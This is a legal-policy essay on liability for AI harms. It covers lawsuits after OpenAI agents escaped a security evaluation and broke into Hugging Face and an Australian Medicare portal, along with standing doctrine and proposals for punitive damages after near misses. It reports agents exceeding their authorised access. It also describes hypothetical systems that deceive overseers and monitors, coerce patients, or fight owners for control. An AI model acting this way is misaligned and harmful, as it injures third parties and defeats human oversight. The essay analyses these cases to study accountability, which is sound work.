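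Outside scrutiny has been narrow. OpenAI let three investigators spend a total of six days on its premises: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They were studying how the agents reasoned and cooperated in one attack, not searching for other victims. In the case of the Medicare portal, OpenAI itself gave the first assurance that the agent had seen no patient records.

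### What an affected organisation could claim

In the United States, an organisation in Hugging Face's position could try an old tort, a modern statute or ordinary negligence.

Trespass to chattels, the old tort of interfering with someone's movable property, is hard to apply to computers when the intruder leaves them working. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The California Supreme Court ruled for him by four votes to three, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. The court did not count the time staff lost reading the emails, since that was not an injury to the computers, and it held that Intel could not create an injury through its own efforts to block them.

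Hugging Face would have a much better case than Intel. The agents gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems, and according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a report on the DeepLearning.AI site, the company rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, but a machine that its owner has to rebuild is fairly clearly impaired. Services Australia would have little to sue for under *Hamidi* if the portal went on working as before. By OpenAI's account, the agent read parts of some internal files, listed others and created one small test file.

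The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes harm easier to show. It is a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue under certain conditions, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, so twenty hours of a consultant's time at $250 an hour is enough. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events, so it must have passed the threshold easily. Services Australia, whose analysts worked overnight, probably did too, and the Act covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce.

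Under this definition, much of the loss that counts is the cost of finding out what happened and dealing with it. Until 11 September, nobody at Services Australia had spent any time on the intrusion, so the agency had little or no loss of this kind. OpenAI's email prompted the spending that would support a claim. A company that never learns of an intrusion may therefore never have a claim under the Act, even if the intruder copied everything it had. The Act does allow for late discovery, since a victim can sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

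OpenAI's own report would supply much of the evidence for a negligence claim. The company's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents in a security evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July a second alert led staff to an administrator-level compromise of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made some repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents were on the public internet again the next day. According to CyberScoop's coverage of the report, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach.

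A jury could well find that a reasonable company would have kept the evaluations switched off for longer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects plaintiffs to have to prove this kind of negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he says American courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable (liable regardless of fault) if they see the technology as socially useful. He adds that negligence is hard to prove while the industry's norms of reasonable care are still forming.

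The harder elements here are duty and injury. Courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost trade when residents moved away from a leaking gas storage site. Hugging Face is better placed because the agents got into its own machines, which makes its claim more like a property owner's than like those of the businesses. But judges have not settled how far an intrusion into data counts as damage to property, and a defendant would argue that the cost of an investigation is a purely financial loss.

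### Whose intention counts when software breaks in

The hacking statutes also require intent or knowledge, which negligence does not. The federal Act covers someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and California's equivalent requires access "knowingly and without permission". A software agent cannot be a defendant, so a plaintiff has to link the access to the intent or knowledge of a person or company.

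Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the federal Act and how the case differs from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread through the early internet and crashed thousands of machines. He had not meant to crash them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage.

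That ruling helps a plaintiff less than it seems to, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI built an environment meant to contain its agents, and it maintains that everything they did outside it was unintended. On the published facts, its conduct is closer to a failure of containment than to a deliberate intrusion.

A plaintiff might instead try to show intent from the agents' reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a complaint that relies on the METR investigation for the claim that some agents treated their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. But a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's post-mortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In any case, the established common-law view is that a computer program is an instrument of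 whoever uses it. An employer can be liable for an employee's intentional wrong because the employee is a person who can form an intention. A court would have to extend that rule considerably to treat a model's reasoning as its developer's intention.

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, cited in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, took a similar view of the law as it already stood, holding that the operator is responsible. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, however, and if a statute requires knowledge, they must show that somebody at the company had it.

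The remaining route is wilful blindness, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact to be highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July show that some OpenAI staff knew the agents were breaking rules inside the company, but the alerts do not by themselves show that anyone believed the agents would enter Hugging Face. OpenAI maintains in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications. Internal messages might contradict this, but only a lawsuit or an official investigation would force the company to produce them.

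However, each further incident weakens the defence. A developer that knows its agents have broken into one company, and runs similar agents with similar controls, will find it much harder to claim it did not expect the next break-in.

### The victim that did not sue and the group that did

Hugging Face had the best claim but chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave a lack of time and resources as the reason, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. He asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, and OpenAI had agreed to neither when the article appeared. In court, Hugging Face would have had to prove what the intrusion had cost.

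He had also publicly accepted that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and OpenAI had added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models. A company whose business is hosting AI has little to gain from years of litigation with one of the largest AI developers. So a victim can know about the harm, know who caused it and have a good claim, and still not sue.

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a California state court. It asked for an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to other people's computers, including through its agents. It did not ask for damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

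LASST does not claim that an agent attacked LASST's systems, so it could not sue directly under California's hacking law, which allows civil claims only by owners and lessees of the computers or data. It relied instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on a business's breach of another law. Since a 2004 ballot measure, a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. LASST alleges as its injury that it diverted dozens of hours of staff time from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident.

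California precedent gives this argument some support. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent some 200 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The time counted because the policy threatened the association's existing mission and the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's ordinary work. A federal court would probably have dismissed the case at the start. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot gain standing by spending money on gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's conduct.

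Even if LASST wins, it can get an order about future conduct but no payment for Hugging Face. The order it seeks also includes the word "knowingly", so every attempt to enforce it would raise the problem of intent again.

Public officials have more room to act. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. Eight sued the company on 14 October, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes many of their allegations as echoes of earlier claims against the social media company Meta. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports a 12 November suit by several non-profits, which concerns future catastrophes and seeks to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies.

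The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that the inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. An OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. As far as press reports show, no organisation whose systems the agents entered had sued or announced a settlement by early December.

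### When the law says that nothing happened to you

The agents targeted organisations, which hold files about people. If an intruder opened an American's file but caused no theft or other visible consequence, that person would face a barrier to suing under the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold a service that warned businesses if a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not trade with. The service compared only first and last names. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, and the dealer refused to sell to him after seeing such an alert. He sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people whose files contained an alert. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully violated a federal statute by failing to follow reasonable procedures to keep its files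 accurate. It awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court then divided the class by five votes to four. The 1,853 members whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the seven months the case covered had standing. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone in that period. They could not claim damages for it in federal court, although Congress had given them a right to sue and a jury had found in their favour.

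Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion starts from the constitutional rule that federal courts decide only real disputes. A plaintiff must have a concrete injury, and a breach of a statute is not enough. A court treats an intangible injury as concrete if it closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. A false alert resembles defamation, which requires the defendant to communicate the falsehood to someone else. Kavanaugh compared the unsent alerts to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

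The 6,332 also argued that they had faced a serious risk that TransUnion would send the alerts. The Court answered that a risk of future harm may justify an order to prevent it, but can justify damages only if the harm occurs or the risk causes a separate injury, such as distress. The plaintiffs had offered no evidence that they knew about the alerts. If they won, Kavanaugh wrote, many would "first learn that they were 'injured' when they received a check". He added that enforcing the law in general is the job of the executive branch, which answers to voters, and that Congress may not give that job to people who have suffered no harm.

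In *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021), the American privacy law scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron attack nearly every step of the Court's reasoning. They argue that for most of American history a plaintiff could sue over the violation of a right alone. They consider the Court's view of privacy harm too narrow, because people suffer when inaccurate and damaging data about them circulates, well before they can point to a lost sale. They also object that Congress chose private suits as a means of enforcement as part of a legislative bargain, and that a court that blocks those suits leaves few people to enforce the duties Congress created.

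Justice Thomas made a version of the historical argument in dissent. He distinguished duties owed to the public at large from duties owed to an individual, and would have let a person sue over any breach of a duty owed to them. Justice Kagan criticized the desk drawer comparison, arguing that TransUnion's business was selling credit reports, so it was hardly speculative that it would sell these. TransUnion had sent out 23 percent of the alerts within seven months, which supports her argument.

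The majority's strongest point is about the executive, because without some limit Congress could let anybody sue anybody over any breach of federal law. But the false alerts were about the 6,332 people themselves, and TransUnion owed them the duty of accuracy. Thomas's distinction would have kept strangers out of court without excluding the people in the files. The Court's remark about the cheque also counts against its own conclusion, at least for anyone who cares about deterrence, because a company that keeps its errors hidden from the people affected is in a better legal position than one whose customers find out and worry.

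### If an agent has read your file

On the available evidence, the Medicare intrusion had no individual victims. The portal held aggregate figures that identify nobody, according to Dnews' *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα*. At Hugging Face, the agents retrieved private datasets and copied some of the rows into public ones. That is much closer to the disclosure that *TransUnion* requires. But the agents were looking for test questions and answers, so the owner of such a dataset has probably lost the value of a secret benchmark rather than personal privacy.

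Suppose, though, that the Australian agent had opened a million American patients' records, found nothing useful for its task and moved on. Nobody at the developer reads the records, and the developer later deletes the logs. If the patients rely on the analogy with defamation, a footnote in *TransUnion* weakens their case. The plaintiffs there had argued that TransUnion disclosed the alerts to the firm that printed its letters. The Court replied that such a claim generally needs evidence that someone read the document and did not merely process it. No court in 2021 had reason to consider whether a language model reads a file or merely processes it.

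The patients would do better to rely on intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of prying into someone's private affairs, which doesn't require the intruder to tell anyone what they found. *TransUnion* lists it among the traditional harms. But the intrusion must be intentional, and the developer would again answer that it intended nothing.

Lower courts have been more receptive to victims of data breaches than *TransUnion* might suggest. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the federal appeals court in New York held that a former employee had standing after an intruder obtained her name and social security number. The court treated the exposure as similar to publishing private facts, and also counted the money and time she had spent protecting herself. To judge the risk of future misuse, the same court asks whether the intruder was deliberately after the data, whether anyone has already misused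 part of it, and how sensitive it is. Medical records are sensitive, but if an agent stumbled on them while looking for spending figures, the patients' case would be weak on the other two factors. They would have a stronger claim if a criminal gang had taken the same files.

State courts need not follow the federal rule, and Thomas pointed out that the majority's decision might send such cases to them. Whether a patient could sue there would depend on whether the state requires a concrete injury.

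### Telling people that they are victims

All of this assumes the patients find out. In 2003 California began requiring organisations to tell people when an intruder had acquired certain personal data about them, and by 2018 all fifty American states had such a law. The European Union's data protection regulation requires an organisation to report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

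The usual justification for breach notification laws is that people who know about a breach can protect themselves, for example by changing passwords or freezing their credit. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that adopting these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. But a notice also helps to find a plaintiff. It informs the recipient of a possible wrong, gives a date and names an organisation that may have been careless. Lawyers can then look for others who received the same letter. After *TransUnion*, a notice may even help to create the injury needed to sue, because only someone who knows about a breach can feel distress or take reasonable precautions.

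A breach notification letter doesn't give its recipient a viable claim by itself, and most recipients have no other evidence to show a judge. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), by Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, examined more than 230 federal suits. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring.

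The incidents of 2026 expose a more basic gap in notification laws. These laws put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data because they assume it will be the first to discover a breach. An ordinary intruder would be unlikely to obey such a duty anyway. In the Medicare case, the organisation with the duty did not know about the breach, while OpenAI, which developed the intruding agent, had a written record of the entry. OpenAI had a legal department and could have sent a notice promptly, but the breach laws were not written for an intruder of that sort. California's frontier AI law does require developers to report certain serious incidents, but the reports go to a state office.

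The laws also typically cover only listed items such as social security numbers, bank details and medical records, so an intruder can take source code, aggregate statistics or an unpublished dataset without triggering them. Many of the laws let the organisation stay silent if it judges that harm is unlikely. That is difficult to judge when the intruder is an AI agent, because the best evidence of what it read and copied is in the developer's logs. Delangue's request for the full record of the agents' actions may therefore have mattered as much as the $100 million.

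An obvious fix would be to require developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, whatever data is involved. If the European limit of 72 hours had applied from the date by which OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. The requirement would not have shortened the 54 days before the 72 hours began, when the evidence was in logs that OpenAI had not yet reviewed.

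## Catastrophe and near misses: damages for harm that did not happen

A near miss is an event that caused little harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Some of the 2026 intrusions may qualify, because agents that break out of a test and into another company could do far more damage another time. If someone sues over a near miss, the court normally makes the defendant pay only for the small harm that happened. If the catastrophe happens, the defendant may pay little or nothing, because no court or claimant remains or because the money has run out. Gabriel Weil proposes that, after a near miss, courts make the defendant pay for the risk of catastrophe, while somebody can still sue and the defendant can still pay.

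### Why the threat of bankruptcy is not enough

Liability may not do enough to deter a disaster even when there are people left to sue, because a company can't lose more than it has. Weil explains in Noema that once a possible disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care how much bigger it could be.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The table gives Ramakrishnan's figures for the cost of three safety regimes and the chance of disaster under each. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

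| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus the developer's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is much the best for society. The developer, which can lose at most $5 billion, does best with the basic one.

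Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, uses the example to defend negligence against strict liability. A developer that faces strict liability goes bankrupt after a disaster whatever precautions it took. Under negligence it might survive by proving that it took reasonable care, so precautions are worth more to it. That could lead the developer to adopt the advanced regime. If it expected a court to find its care reasonable, it would pay $50 million and face no liability, which is cheaper than $60 million. But no liability rule that applies only after a disaster can make the comprehensive regime worth $200 million to this developer, because its expected loss with no precautions is only $100 million.

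### Charging for the risk after a small accident

The expected harm is far smaller than the disaster itself. With the basic regime, a 1 percent chance of a $200 billion disaster is an expected harm of $2 billion, which the developer could pay out of its $5 billion. Suppose the developer knew that a small accident would come first, and that a court would then charge it for the risk it had taken. It would owe $2 billion with the basic regime but only $200 million with the comprehensive one, so the comprehensive regime would be its cheapest choice.

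Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would use punitive damages for this charge. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. Patients fall ill and sue. The system's deployers were lucky, in a sense, because its flaw was exposed while it was pursuing a modest goal. They probably could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in such a limited way.

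The damages would depend on how much uninsurable risk the company created by deploying this system in the way it did, and on how far costly measures to prevent the small harm would also have reduced that risk. Preventing an AI system from deceiving its overseers would probably reduce the risk of catastrophe a good deal, whereas correcting its arithmetic on drug doses might hardly affect it.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he supposes that a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. With eight billion people alive, the expected harms are

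1 million × $10 million ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion

8 billion × $10 million ÷ 1 million = $80 billion.

The total is $81 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely disaster, even without counting future generations. Weil also describes a company with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. The expected harm of $80 billion exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion, so the project is a bad bet for the world, but it is an excellent one for the company, which bears only a tiny fraction of the harm.

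Existing law would put a much lower value on extinction, because damages for a death leave out what the dead person lost. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, with no medical bills and no surviving relatives, damages would logically be zero. Weil thinks judges who accepted the rest of his argument would refuse to follow the law to that conclusion.

### Dividing the total among the people who were hurt

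The expected harm has to reach the defendant as damages in particular cases. Weil gives a formula for this in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the total expected harm that would be too large or disruptive to compensate, here $81 billion. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected compensable harm from the defendant's conduct. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected with the uninsurable risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

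Suppose the trial injured 100 patients and each suffered $100,000 of harm, as in Weil's 2024 article. If the injuries are all of the same kind, each patient receives a hundredth of N, or $810 million. Weil's article uses a smaller risk, a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which makes N $2 billion and gives each patient $20 million.

The last part of the formula uses the connection with catastrophe only to divide the damages among the injured, so it doesn't change the total. Suppose that the system also injured another 100 patients, just as badly, by miscalculating their doses. If EP is 1 for the deceived patients and 0.2 for those who received the wrong dose, EA is 0.6. The deceived patients then receive $67.5 billion in total and the others $13.5 billion, which still adds up to $81 billion.

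A patient with a $100,000 injury doesn't need $810 million to have a reason to sue. Weil's original paper on the scheme, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

The larger difficulty is whether the defendant can pay. Weil's paper set the limit of insurable harm at $1 trillion, far above today's ceiling of about $10 billion. He would have courts start with a low limit and raise it for a developer that proves it could insure itself for more. Compensatory damages would then cover harms below the limit, and only larger harms would enter N. But an award of $81 billion is about eight times what insurers now cover. The richest developers might pay it, but a smaller company could afford neither that award for a near miss nor the $200 billion disaster in Ramakrishnan's example.

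### Foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a similar scheme in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control before they notice anything wrong, and then kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and impose little burden if it isn't. The scenario requires many things to go wrong together, so he expects many more cases in which only some of them go wrong, such as an AI system that tries to hide its plans and fails.

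Hanson would make owners strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and would set the damages at

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm that the victims suffered, and M and F are numbers that the law would fix in advance. N is not an amount of money here, as it is in Weil's formula. It is the number of conditions from a list of eight that contributed to the harm:

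- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property.

In the clinical trial, H is $10 million. Suppose M is $1 million and a jury finds three of the conditions: agency, deception and negligent monitoring. If F is 2, the developer pays $88 million. If F is 10, it pays $11 billion. With all eight conditions and F at 10, the same injuries would cost $1.1 quadrillion, which nobody could pay.

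Hanson's jury would not have to estimate the probability of extinction. Weil objects that several of the eight conditions are matters of degree, so juries would keep much of the discretion Hanson wants to remove. He also sees no good reason to give all eight equal weight. Both objections are fair. Somebody would also have to choose F, and a legislature could not choose it sensibly without some view of how likely a catastrophe is. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested spending a year on a simple formula that approximates Weil's. Weil liked the idea but doesn't think anyone knows enough yet to write one.

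Both schemes also require insurance. Hanson wants people who run a substantial risk of liability to prove that they could pay. Weil mainly wants to bring in someone more cautious than the developer, so that a company whose managers dismiss the danger would have to persuade an insurer before it could deploy its system. But insurers have recently been retreating from AI risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. If this continues, compulsory insurance might stop every developer that lacks the capital to insure itself. Weil accepts that developers who can find neither an insurer nor enough capital should not deploy.

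Both schemes still require a plaintiff who was hurt. Under Weil's formula, a person with no compensatory damages receives no punitive damages. Under Hanson's, M can make even a trivial injury expensive, but the formula applies only if an AI system has harmed somebody. If a nurse had discovered the deception before any patient took the drug, nobody could have sued over the catastrophe, although the developer would have taken the same risk.

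### Catastrophes that give no warning

The most serious objection is that a system may do no small harm before it does enormous harm. Filan worried that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that his scheme would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce a near miss.

He has reasons to hope that most would produce one. An AI system that cares only about the results of its clinical trial may not mind getting caught once it has them. Another might try to seize control too early and fail. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer could not be sure which it had built. Weil adds that the scheme can work without developers paying any damages, as long as they expect that a near miss would probably come first and would cost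 them a great deal.

However, the right award depends heavily on how likely a compensable near miss is. Courts would have to divide N by that probability, as with the damages multiplier for wrongdoers who often escape. If N is $81 billion and the chance of a near miss is one in ten, the award would have to be $810 billion. Weil's formula can make this correction, because CT is the harm a developer should have expected beforehand, including the chance that none would occur. But in explaining how to estimate CT, he treats it as the harm the system has actually done, which gives an award of only $81 billion.

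In Ramakrishnan's example, there is a one-in-ten chance of a near miss. If the court does not correct for that chance, the developer's cheapest choice is the advanced regime, at about $175 million, compared with $225 million for the comprehensive regime. If the court does correct for it, a developer with only the basic regime owes $20 billion, four times its assets.

### Preventing the lawsuits without preventing the catastrophe

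A developer might train its systems to avoid the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil worries about this too, though he sees no strong reason to expect it.

His formula gives some protection. If the developer in the clinical trial prevented 99 of the 100 injuries without reducing the large risk, it would save $9.9 million in compensation but no punitive damages, because the remaining patient would be entitled to the whole $81 billion. If it also prevented the last injury, it would avoid the $81 billion too. The scheme therefore rewards a developer far more for eliminating its small accidents entirely than for making them rarer, even if the large risk stays the same.

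Ramakrishnan describes a related problem with AI lawsuits in general. A developer that tests its model thoroughly can use the tests to show that it took care, but plaintiffs can use them to show that it knew of a danger. If a developer lets customers use its model only through its own servers, victims may be able to use the logs to prove which model carried out a cyberattack. This is much harder to prove if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. He argues that strict liability makes these incentives worse, because a developer that chooses the riskier form of release no longer has to fear that a jury will find the choice negligent.

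Near-miss damages would give developers a much stronger reason to avoid leaving evidence. Weil addresses this by defining N to cover what the developer should have known as well as what it did know. The developer could not then plead ignorance, but a plaintiff would still have to show what the tests the developer never ran would have found.

### Asking a jury for a one in a million probability

Jurors would have to decide whether a system's chance of causing extinction was one in a million or one in ten million, a question on which experts disagree deeply. Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering without a market price to guide them, and that each side would call its own experts. He also thinks that testing the system could help. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing catastrophe that way, and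 another would estimate the chance that it would try if it could. If those chances were one in 100 and one in 10,000, the risk from that route would be one in a million. Adding up the risks from all the routes tested would give a minimum for N.

The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it before deployment. The accident suggests that the system was more dangerous than its developer believed, but the developer will presumably withdraw it, so the remaining danger is smaller. Weil wants experts to ignore both effects when they estimate probabilities, although he allows that the way the system failed can show what the developer should have known. Jurors would find that distinction hard to apply with the injured patients in the courtroom.

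Weil argues that juries can be wildly inaccurate as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect. But when estimates differ by factors of a thousand, a single high one can make up most of the average. If nine juries put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million and one puts it at 1 in 10,000, nine awards are $8 billion each and the other is $8 trillion. The average is about $807 billion, but nearly all of it comes from an award that no company could pay, so developers would expect to pay much less.

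Weil's stronger reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. A regulator deciding how much testing to demand must also estimate the risk before any system has failed. This is right, but a regulator can require better security without stating a probability. Under Weil's scheme, a jury's tenfold error in estimating the probability would make the damages wrong by the same factor.

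### Malice, recklessness and the ratio of damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement and hold developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, but he doesn't expect judges to drop the requirement for punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell made the economic case for a similar change in 1998, and he points out that courts did not follow them. Many lawyers think the purpose of punitive damages is to express society's disapproval, and disapproval makes little sense when the defendant was careful. State legislatures could change the rule, though he notes that statutes reforming tort law nearly always make it harder to sue.

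Ramakrishnan thinks existing law reaches further than Weil says. In his view, a developer would invite punitive damages if it argued that it had been unable to reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behaviour and had released the model anyway. But recklessness usually means disregarding a known and substantial risk, and a court might not call a one in a million chance substantial, even if the harm would be extinction.

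The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million in compensation against an insurer that had mishandled a claim against one of its customers. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, though it left room for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes little economic loss. The $20 million awards in Weil's 2024 example are 200 times compensation, and the $810 million awards are 8,100 times. Under a nine-to-one limit, the 100 patients could together receive at most $90 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk.

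One precedent seems to support awarding damages for near misses. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. The leading opinion considered the harm that the defendant's scheme would have done if it had succeeded. It also quoted the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses.

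But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm in its earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff. On that reasoning, a patient in the clinical trial could not collect for the risk to eight billion other people. She could argue that she might have died too, and that $20 million is only twice the value of her life. But the opinion in *TXO* addressed harm that was likely to result, and the chance here was only 0.2 percent.

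Weil suggests that a statute might answer the constitutional objection by giving developers fair warning of what they would owe. That would help with the notice part of the objection. But *Philip Morris* also rests on the unfairness of punishing a defendant for alleged harm to strangers whose claims it has no chance to contest, which a warning does not solve. Of the obstacles to his scheme in the United States, this looks the hardest for a state legislature to remove.

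### The case against relying on tort

Weil concedes several other gaps. Suits are unlikely to work against election disinformation, or against a developer whose published research pushes its rivals into a reckless race. Foreign developers may have no assets that a court can seize, and governments that run AI projects may be immune from suit or indifferent to paying. He also accepts that a developer might release a system that everyone had good reason to think safe but that kills everyone. He doubts that any policy short of an outright ban would prevent that. He also wants public subsidies for safety research, because rivals can freely copy it.

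Dean Ball, an American writer on technology policy, goes much further in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He believes liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent rare catastrophes, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend to disregard them. He adds that nobody has a good quantitative model of catastrophic AI risk, and that many discussions of it don't even define it. He also objects to tort law more broadly, arguing that American judges and juries built most of modern strict liability without a vote, and that it now pays large sums to a lucky few and discourages innovation.

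For ordinary harms, Ball suggests contracts that AI systems would negotiate for each commercial use. The developer might agree to cover most of a florist's losses but a smaller share of a hospital's, and in return it would be shielded from tort claims. He says these contracts would probably not be enough for catastrophic risks. For those, he considers narrow technical standards, with companies that meet them protected from lawsuits, or eventually a collective insurance scheme like the one for American nuclear power.

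Ball's point about managers applies more to ordinary liability than to Weil's version, under which a company might owe damages next year for the risk of a remote catastrophe. His point about missing models applies to both, since nobody can calculate N without a model. Weil rejects the nuclear scheme for AI, because it caps what operators must pay and passes the remaining risk to the public. He thinks this could make sense where regulators know how to make a technology safe, as they do with reactors, but that nobody knows how to make AI safe. Bystanders, who are most of the people a catastrophe could harm, would also have no part in negotiating Ball's contracts. A contract can promise to compensate them, but it would take away their right to sue.

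### Bills and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

Most of the AI tort suits that Ramakrishnan cites are about deaths, mainly suicides that families blame on chatbots. Weil's second factor would be hard to apply to these suits, because a developer that learned to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide might have learned something about controlling AI systems in general, or might only have added a filter.

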